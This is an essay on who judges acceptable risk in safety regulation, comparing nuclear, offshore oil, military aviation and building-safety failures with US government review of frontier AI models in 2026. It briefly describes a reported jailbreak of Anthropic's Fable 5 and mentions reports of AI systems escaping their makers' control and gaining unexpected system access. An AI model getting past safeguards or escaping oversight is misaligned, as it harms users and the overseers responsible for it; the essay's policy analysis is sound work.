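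Williams and Freund think this is better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't have honoured. But they expect less of an outcry over a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and defends deployment anyway than there would have been over a broken promise to pause. They also note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. By Starr's standard, it isn't their job to decide how much risk the public should bear.

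### Using the national interest to block a release

Governments can also invoke the national interest to keep a model off the market. By late June 2026, the US government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over security fears, and OpenAI was reportedly limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer would have to do to get such a model approved for general release. He thought the administration would refuse every request until it knew what to require.

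A false finding that a safety case is inadequate can also do harm. A government may have good reason to block a model whose safety case meets the objective, such as a fear that foreign spies will steal the model. If it gives that reason, the developer can improve its security or challenge the claim. If the regulator instead calls the safety case inadequate, the developer may spend months on further tests that could not change the decision.

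## What happened in nuclear power, offshore oil, defence and building safety

American regulators rejected a version of the national-interest argument in a 1973 case about the Maine Yankee nuclear plant. Some parties wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh a reactor's benefits against its risks before deciding whether it was safe. The commission refused, because a plant is "no safer because it is needed". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, endorsed that reasoning in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to consider the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

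It is too early to know how that order will affect safety. In offshore oil, military aviation and housing, people have already died, and official inquiries have worked out who judged the risks and what pressure they were under.

### "Adequate protection" in US nuclear power

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after years of complaints that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator. By law it must ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a phrase the law doesn't define. The NRC decides what adequate protection requires, and then whether each plant provides it. In 1986 it published numerical safety goals, one of which was that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby face from other accidents. But the NRC treats these numbers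 as aims and has never made them the definition of "adequate".

The 1987 case was about "backfitting", which means ordering the owner of a licensed plant to add a safety feature. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island complained that the NRC's original backfitting rule hadn't made the agency consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement, while the head of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. The NRC invited comments on rules drafted by that task force and by the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. In 1985 it adopted a rule that allowed a backfit only if the extra protection was substantial and worth the cost. Its staff manual let plant owners appeal at each stage of a backfit decision but gave the public no chance to comment.

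The rule exempted backfits that a plant needed for adequate protection, but the NRC said it would still consider cost whenever it revised its view of what adequate protection meant. The D.C. Circuit held that this was illegal and threw out the whole rule. The court read the law as requiring the NRC to ignore cost when it sets the level of adequate protection and when it applies that level to a plant, and as letting it consider cost only when it decides whether to demand more than that. One of the three judges declined to join this part of the opinion because the two sides hadn't disagreed about it.

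The judges also suspected that the NRC had made the rule vague on purpose. In 1988 the agency replaced it with one that it says clearly excludes cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection". The same court upheld the new rule a year later (Environmental Law Reporter, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1989).

The ruling removed one reason for lowering the safety standard, but the judges didn't specify how strict the standard should be. They accepted that adequate protection isn't "a self-defining concept" and that it permits some risk. If the NRC was privately worried about cost, it could still find a technical reason to call the existing safeguards adequate.

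### The 2025 order to reform the NRC

Trump's executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from remote risks without properly considering the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of such caution. It requires the agency to consider nuclear power's benefits to economic and national security whenever it issues licences. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns with those benefits.

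The NRC must carry out the order consistently with the law. Under the 1987 ruling, it may therefore weigh economic benefits when it considers extra safety measures, but presumably not when it decides what adequate protection is. This distinction does not appear in the order.

The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. If a review takes too long, a cap limits the hourly fees the agency can recover from the applicant. American drug reviewers worked under a similar threat to their fees when approvals bunched before their deadlines. The NRC recently approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate of 36 months. The faster approval may be good news, but speed alone doesn't show whether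 reviewers dropped useless paperwork or useful questions.

The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for rewriting the NRC's regulations. In April the commissioners told Congress that they were on track (Nuclear News, *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*, 2026). By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). A broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight was still a proposal that month (Goldberg, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, 2026).

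The NRC did finish several smaller changes. On 22 October it issued a rule that lets companies reuse analyses and test data from reactors built for the energy and war departments. Critics feared this would bypass civilian review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and added a passage confirming that its safety standards had not changed.

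In November the NRC published time limits for hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives the limits as 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the application's complexity. Hearings will now begin before NRC staff have finished their technical review, so opponents may have to argue without seeing its conclusions. The agency also ended the staff's duty to provide a file of documents for each hearing. But it dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.

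The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. Under a rule published on 17 November, the committee would no longer routinely review the NRC's safety research or applications to extend a plant's licence. It would also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to change the committee's role by statute (Keith (2026), *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

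The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must now keep doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the US counterpart of Britain's ALARP. The NRC wants to drop ALARA and require specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and leaving the limits unchanged (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

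Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, questioned the proposal in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They pointed out that it would let plants average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, apply for higher public limits. They asked how the NRC judges whether a new requirement protects people as well as the one it replaces, and requested every formal objection from the agency's staff. Because the NRC is replacing a flexible standard with a more precise rule here, its critics can at least see which protections it wants to remove.

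### Who now judges the reactors

Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, in 2025. The Senate confirmed Nieh and another new member, Doug Weaver, later that year, and Nieh became chairman on 8 January 2026, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026). All five commissioners told Congress in April that the NRC's independence was critical. Nieh defended it again in June, saying "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). Hanson's dismissal may still make a commissioner hesitate before refusing a reactor that the White House wants.

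The NRC has also lost many of the people who check applications. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures that Freedom Bunker quotes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The agency dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outsiders the GAO consulted weren't worried about safety, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell was. He told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". In a separate report, the GAO (2026) said the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received in May 2025.

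Political direction is the best explanation for these changes. The president gave the order in public and listed what he wanted, and Congress had told the NRC in 2024 not to restrict nuclear power unnecessarily. Reactor companies such as Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the rule on reusing test data, but their support alone doesn't make the rule a case of capture.

The government is entitled to want more reactors, and perhaps to accept more risk to get them. But it hasn't asked Congress to replace "adequate protection" with a lower standard, and the NRC insists that it isn't lowering the standard itself. If the new rules do reduce protection, nobody will have openly accepted the extra risk.

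### Piper Alpha and the transfer of offshore safety

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Fuel leaked and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990.

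The platform's operator, Occidental, had never had to produce a safety case. Offshore law consisted largely of detailed regulations, and Cullen complained that many of them prescribed solutions rather than setting objectives and had not kept up with the technology. The Department of Energy enforced these regulations and also licensed oil fields and encouraged production.

One of the department's inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1988 and missed failings that were easy to find, including some in the permit system that should have warned the night shift about the missing valve. Cullen concluded that the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use in assessing how Occidental managed safety. The inspector had little experience or guidance, and the department had been short of inspectors for years.

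Incapacity fits this evidence better than capture. Cullen didn't find that Occidental had bought or bullied its inspector. Political priorities probably contributed to the incapacity, though. In his 1982 book *The Other Price of Britain's Oil*, the criminologist W. G. Carson argued that British governments in the 1970s let safety lag behind because they were in such a hurry to get oil ashore. In 1980 a government committee considered moving offshore safety out of the department. Most members wanted to leave it there, but two trade unionists dissented.

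Cullen in effect sided with the dissenters. He recommended giving the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which he thought had a better approach to regulation and which already dealt with safety reports from chemical plants on land. The transfer took place in 1991. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to submit a safety case and barred an installation from operating until HSE had accepted it.

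HSE partly defined what "acceptable" meant. Every platform needed a refuge where workers could survive a fire until they escaped, and HSE's guidance set a limit of about one in a thousand a year on the chance of an accident destroying the refuge too soon. Operators also had to reduce the risk further if that was reasonably practicable. A platform at the limit would have about a 2.5% chance of losing its refuge this way over 25 years. Many people would find that alarming, but they can see the limit and object to it.

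Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. Such disasters were also rare before then, so this record alone doesn't prove that safety cases prevented one.

### The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The United States kept detailed rules for offshore drilling. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, enforced them and could stop a well. It was also responsible for making money from drilling, by leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments.

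On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Hours before the blowout, the crew had misread a "negative pressure test", which checks whether a well is sealed. The presidential commission noted in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that the rules of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) did not require this test or explain how to do it. A few days before the blowout, BP had asked permission to place a cement plug much deeper than the rules normally allowed, and MMS had agreed within about 90 minutes.

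Detailed rules failed here because they left out a critical test and because the regulator quickly waived a requirement they did contain. The waiver left a written record, however, so investigators knew what to criticise.

There is more evidence of capture at MMS than at Britain's energy department. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that nearly a third of the staff in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. In 2010 the inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with the company, and recorded no violations.

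The industry also resisted stricter rules. In 1991, MMS began considering whether to require companies to have a formal safety management system. It settled for a voluntary one after they objected, and a compulsory system came only after the blowout. An industry group and the White House also opposed the agency's attempt to get better reports of accidents and near misses.

However, none of this proves that a gift or a job offer caused the Macondo approvals. The royalty programme didn't regulate drilling, and most of the misconduct in Louisiana took place before 2007. The presidential commission also found that MMS systematically lacked the money, training and engineering experience to oversee deep-water drilling. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that people were too quick to call the agency captured after the spill. On his account,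 it concentrated on revenue largely because politicians and the public wanted it to.

The strongest evidence for capture is that companies repeatedly and successfully resisted new rules over almost twenty years. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that the companies knew they were acting against the public interest. Industry influence and the agency's lack of capacity probably reinforced each other. An agency with few experienced engineers depends on the companies for technical advice, and the companies have little reason to demand that it hire more.

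### Steinzor's case against importing safety cases

The presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the North Sea's safety cases. It noted that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of better-staffed regulators, stronger unions or different kinds of work.

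Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed the idea in a 2011 article, *Lessons from the North Sea*. A safety-case regime depends on a regulator that can challenge an operator's argument, and she doubted that the American agency would have the staff or skill to do so. She also objected that operators' safety cases were not public, and that ALARP gave the regulator and the company too much room to agree between themselves on how much danger workers should face. If MMS could not resist the industry when it had written rules to enforce, it would hardly have done better in private discussions about what was reasonable.

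Steinzor's point about skill is hard to answer, because judging whether an argument about a whole platform holds together takes more experience than using a checklist to spot that a required valve is missing. Her objection gives less support to the idea that MMS would have been safer with its existing rules, which did not cover the test that the crew misread. BP would have had to address that test in a good safety case, but a regulator as weak as MMS might have accepted a bad one.

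The US government replaced MMS with separate agencies for leasing, safety and revenue. It required companies to adopt safety-management systems, but not to get a full safety case accepted before drilling.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case itself failed in Britain's air force. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft, a type that first flew in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The pipe had run close to fuel tanks for decades.

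The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. It was meant to find this sort of danger and to show that the remaining risks were tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the analysis. The ministry team that managed the Nimrod decided whether to accept the work, with advice from QinetiQ, a defence technology company. The same team managed the aircraft's budget and had to keep it available to the air force, so in effect the ministry was judging itself.

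Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and he found that it had deliberately not told the ministry how much work remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then handled the unfinished hazards badly. The safety case included the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but labelled it "improbable".

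Haddon-Cave thought everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. They regarded the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. In effect, they had reversed the reviewer's usual presumption that a system is unsafe.

The pressure was mainly financial. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation responsible for maintaining military equipment had to cut its costs by 20% over five years. Haddon-Cave found that the cuts and repeated reorganisations had distracted officials from airworthiness. Ministers were responsible for the cuts, but none of them ordered anyone to accept a weak safety case for the Nimrod, so this wasn't political direction in the ordinary sense.

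Capture doesn't fit well either. BAE withheld information and benefited from the safety case's acceptance, but Haddon-Cave described a careless customer, not one whose standards the company had gradually shifted in its own favour. Incapacity is the best explanation, if it includes people who had the skill to find the problem but didn't look. Haddon-Cave concluded that with proper care the safety case would have revealed the danger and the crew would not have died.

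A more clearly worded standard would have achieved little here, because nobody checked whether the safety case met the existing one. The government accepted his proposal for a separate military aviation regulator, which began work in 2010.

### Walls that "adequately resist the spread of fire"

English building regulations require a building's external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given its height, use and position. In June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside wall and up to the roof in under half an hour, and killed 72 people. Contractors had covered the tower during a recent refurbishment with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry under Martin Moore-Bick found in 2019 that the walls had not met the requirement and had actively helped the fire to spread.

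The legal duty was vague, and in practice most builders relied on government guidance called Approved Document B to define "adequately". The guidance set a fairly precise test, but it was the wrong one, because it accepted panels whose surface met a standard called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests and was a poor guide to what would happen if the core caught fire.

Officials had many chances to discover the danger of combustible cladding before the Grenfell Tower fire. A parliamentary committee recommended stricter requirements for cladding in 1999. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large test commissioned by the government, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. After a fire killed six people in another London tower in 2009, a coroner asked for a review of the guidance. The department responsible had not completed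 it when Grenfell burned.

In its final report in September 2024, the inquiry concluded that by 2016 the department was well aware of the danger and had failed to act. It found that the government's aim of cutting regulation so dominated the department's thinking that officials "ignored, delayed or disregarded" even matters of life and death. It also found that the department had left the guidance largely to one official, with too little supervision.

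The inquiry accused manufacturers of "systematic dishonesty". It found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were when folded into the shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and then marketed the product without disclosing them. Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product.

The bodies that should have caught such deception had reasons not to offend the industry. The Building Research Establishment, which ran many of the tests, was privatised in 1997 and from then on relied on paying customers. According to the inquiry, the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building inspections, was unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation. At Grenfell, building control was the responsibility of the local council,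 which also owned the tower. The council's staff failed to check the design properly, and the inquiry found that they had too little time and knowledge.

The failures at Grenfell need more than one explanation. The council's inspectors failed through incapacity. The government neglected the guidance mostly because of political direction, as ministers wanted fewer rules for their own reasons. The testing and inspection bodies came closest to capture. Manufacturers knowingly misled some of them, and others adjusted their conduct to suit paying customers. Even if Celotex's test had been honest, the council might still have approved the cladding, because the guidance would still have pointed it to Class 0.

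### The cases compared

| Case | Standard | Who judged it | Pressure | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 2025–26 | "Adequate protection" | The NRC | Presidential order, deadlines, loss of staff | Faster licensing, with an unknown effect on safety | Political direction |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Detailed regulations | Department of Energy | The department's interest in production, too few inspectors | 167 deaths, and transfer of safety to HSE | Incapacity |
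| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Detailed regulations | MMS | Revenue, industry lobbying, gifts and jobs | 11 deaths, a huge spill and the end of MMS | Capture and incapacity together |
| Nimrod, 2006 | Risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | The ministry team that managed the aircraft | Budget cuts, belief that the aircraft was safe, a contractor's concealment | 14 deaths, and a new military regulator | Incapacity |
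| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Walls that "adequately resist the spread of fire" | Council inspectors, using government guidance | Manufacturers' deception, a drive to cut regulation | 72 deaths | Political direction, incapacity and some capture |

Regulators failed under both detailed rules, at Piper Alpha and Macondo, and more open standards, with the Nimrod and at Grenfell. A more consistent feature is that whoever judged safety had another interest in the outcome. The Department of Energy wanted oil produced, MMS wanted revenue, the ministry team wanted its aircraft flying, and the council was inspecting its own building. The NRC order now also gives the agency the task of "facilitating nuclear power".

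These cases alone don't show whether pressure on a regulator makes a disaster more likely. Four of the five are included because people died, and inquiries rarely examine a regulator whose industry has had no disaster. Suppose that 60 of 100 regulators are under pressure from industry or ministers, and that each of the 100 has the same 5% chance of a disaster. On average, five regulators will have a disaster, and three of those will have been under pressure. Inquiries would find the pressure in those three cases and probably blame it, even though it made no difference in this example. To learn whether pressure matters, someone would have to study the other 95 regulators just as closely.

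The selection also can't be used to estimate how often safety cases work. Only the Nimrod had a safety case that reviewers wrongly accepted. If HSE has rejected dangerous plans for North Sea platforms, or an operator has fixed a fault while writing its own safety case, those successes are missing because there was no disaster for a judge to investigate. Cases where regulators were too strict are also missing, because blocking a safe reactor doesn't lead to a public inquiry.

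Hindsight affects the inquiries too. Haddon-Cave knew which of the Nimrod's many hazards had killed the crew, but the reviewers in 2004 did not. Still, his harshest findings hardly depend on hindsight, because anyone reviewing the safety case could have noticed that about 40% of the hazards were still open without knowing about the fire.

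## How governments reviewed frontier AI models in 2026

After Piper Alpha and Grenfell, public inquiries worked out who had judged the risk and what standard they had used. Nobody outside the US government can yet do the same for the frontier AI models it restricted in 2026, because it never published a standard.

American officials decided, in effect, whether two of the most capable models could go on general sale. The process wasn't a safety-case regime, because no federal law required a developer to argue that its model was safe enough, and no official had to accept or reject such an argument. But the officials' decisions show what happens when a government judges models against a standard it doesn't disclose.

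### The June order on voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for government access to the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

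The NSA's threshold determines which models the government will examine, not which are safe enough to release. The order contains neither a risk objective nor a request for an argument from the developer, so it lacks two of the four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not detect a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

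The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a two-day review would comply. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that in late May the White House seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. Lobbying probably contributed to the shorter period, though officials may have had reasons of their own.

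The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or pre-approval.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later, the government turned to export controls instead. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

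The directive came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's account, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

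According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had reportedly sent the administration a report on a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, the more powerful model, and the White House was worried that China could gain access to the model. If that is right, the government had a much better reason to act than Anthropic's statement suggests. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence, which the government hasn't released.

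Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 amounted to a short safety argument. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks exist for every model on the market. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and on monitoring to catch the ones that succeed.

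Whether the safeguards are adequate depends on the regulator's standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the model and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, so that one succeeds. A regulator that tolerated no successful jailbreak would have to refuse the model and, if Anthropic is right, every competing model too. If the regulator instead tolerated one success a year, provided the damage stayed below a stated amount, it might accept the model. In a safety-case regime, Anthropic would have had to estimate that damage and the regulator would have had to state its standard, but neither did so publicly.

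Anthropic's defence was partly that Fable 5 posed risks comparable to those of models already in use. Five developers could each use the same marginal-risk reasoning to claim that they add almost nothing to the danger.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the model returned with new guardrails that restricted what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models.

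The new guardrails may have fixed a real flaw. Officials may instead have learned that the flaw was never serious, or Anthropic may have won approval by bargaining, since Cato notes that it had to hold private talks with the White House. The public record is consistent with all three explanations, and the next developer would draw a very different lesson from each about how to get a model approved.

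### The limited release of GPT-5.6

There is less evidence about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that in late June the company appeared to be limiting the model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Cato refers to a "reported request" from the White House and a delayed rollout, and counts GPT-5.6 among the models that the government withheld and later let back on the market.

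The government may have needed only to ask because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Fable 5. Cato argues that companies will now expect retaliation if they refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. That is a reasonable inference about incentives, but no threat to OpenAI has been made public, and the company may have agreed because it shared the government's worries.

### The unpublished framework

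The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, and the White House arranged to discuss the framework with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

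By then, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had written to the White House to ask for its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

### The federal testing centre

The government's main civilian body for testing AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few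 months.

Ball writes that the dismissed director had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is rare experience for a government official. He adds that the centre's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models and could not talk to other agencies. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

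Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press gives no example of a finding that the White House changed.

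The centre never had the independence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is supposed to have. It belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president, and that secretary signed the letter about Fable 5. An informal reporting line may therefore add little to the White House's power over the centre. The end of publication probably matters more, because when the centre published its results, a White House that wanted a different answer would have had to contradict them in public. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

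Even a fully independent centre would struggle to judge a safety case with these resources. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave. For instance, a tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

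Trump has put a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, thinks this arrangement treats model safety as a national-security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and that it draws attention away from risks to consumers and civil rights.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

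Officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December and agreed on a timetable (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. Those controls should check, among other things, that models don't gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls and will "aim" for an independent committee of each board to have met to review compliance.

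An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The company will also pay the auditor and, as far as the milestones show, write the standards. Before the Grenfell fire, private testing and inspection bodies were reluctant to offend paying customers, and an AI auditor who wants the contract renewed could be just as reluctant. None of the milestones specifies how much risk is acceptable.

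### Strictness, favouritism and secrecy

Ball and Cato both think the government was arbitrarily strict. As soon as Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that it would create compulsory licensing in practice, and he regarded the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. His prediction of blanket refusals until there was a standard was too pessimistic, because the government let Fable 5 return a month before it had finished the framework. But officials reversed their decision in 18 days without a finished standard, which supports his complaint that nobody knew the requirements.

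Ball has an interest in this question because he now works at OpenAI, although he wrote that his essay did not represent the company's views. He grants that the government's worries about catastrophic risk are legitimate and that it was right to want to act.

Cato calls the arrangement worse in some ways than formal pre-approval, which it also opposes for AI. When the Food and Drug Administration turns down a drug company, the company gets reasons tied to specific risks, and Congress can oversee the agency, but Anthropic had neither protection. Cato fears that an administration with this much freedom will punish companies it dislikes and help its friends.

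The restriction on Anthropic's model gives that fear some basis because, as Axios points out, the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company. But the government also restricted a model from OpenAI, which was not blacklisted. A general concern about models with strong cyber capabilities would explain both restrictions, while a plan to punish Anthropic would explain only the first.

Stan's article describes a different kind of favouritism. The White House previewed the framework for selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Suppose there are ten plausible safety tests, each taking a week, and the government cares about only three. A company that has seen the framework can finish in three weeks, while one that hasn't must run all ten to be sure of covering those three, and so loses seven more weeks of a sales period that Ball puts at only a few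 months.

That advantage may be small for now. Semafor cites a Politico report that the government would vet only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. Most small companies would then never face the tests. The disadvantage would fall on a newcomer just as it caught up with the leaders, when they would most want it delayed. There is no evidence that the leaders asked the White House to keep the framework secret for this reason.

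The best defence of secrecy is a Semafor column, which argues that the government has no standard to hide: "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows exactly how large language models work or whether people can fully control them, and the column compares this with aviation in the 1920s, when flying was new and often fatal. It describes the framework mainly as a way for the government to learn early what new models can do. Officials would want to keep that knowledge secret anyway, because it could help with both cyberattack and defence. The column also concedes that people would not accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars.

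This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would help hostile states and a developer could train its model to pass them. It is a much weaker reason to keep the standard secret. An examination board can publish the syllabus and the pass mark without publishing next year's questions, and the government could announce what kinds of harm it tests for and what result would lead it to object. If its methods are too immature for that, it could say so. The defence also works only if early access is just a preview, and after June developers had good reason to think that officials could stop a release if they disliked what they saw.

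### Who sets the acceptable risk in Europe and California

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act sets no numerical limit on these risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, leaves each company that signs it to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Before releasing a model, the company decides whether the risk meets those criteria and explains its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

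Such a report is much like a safety case, but the company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve it, and the Commission judges it afterwards. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The developer therefore proposes the standard, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it's hard to predict how lenient it will be.

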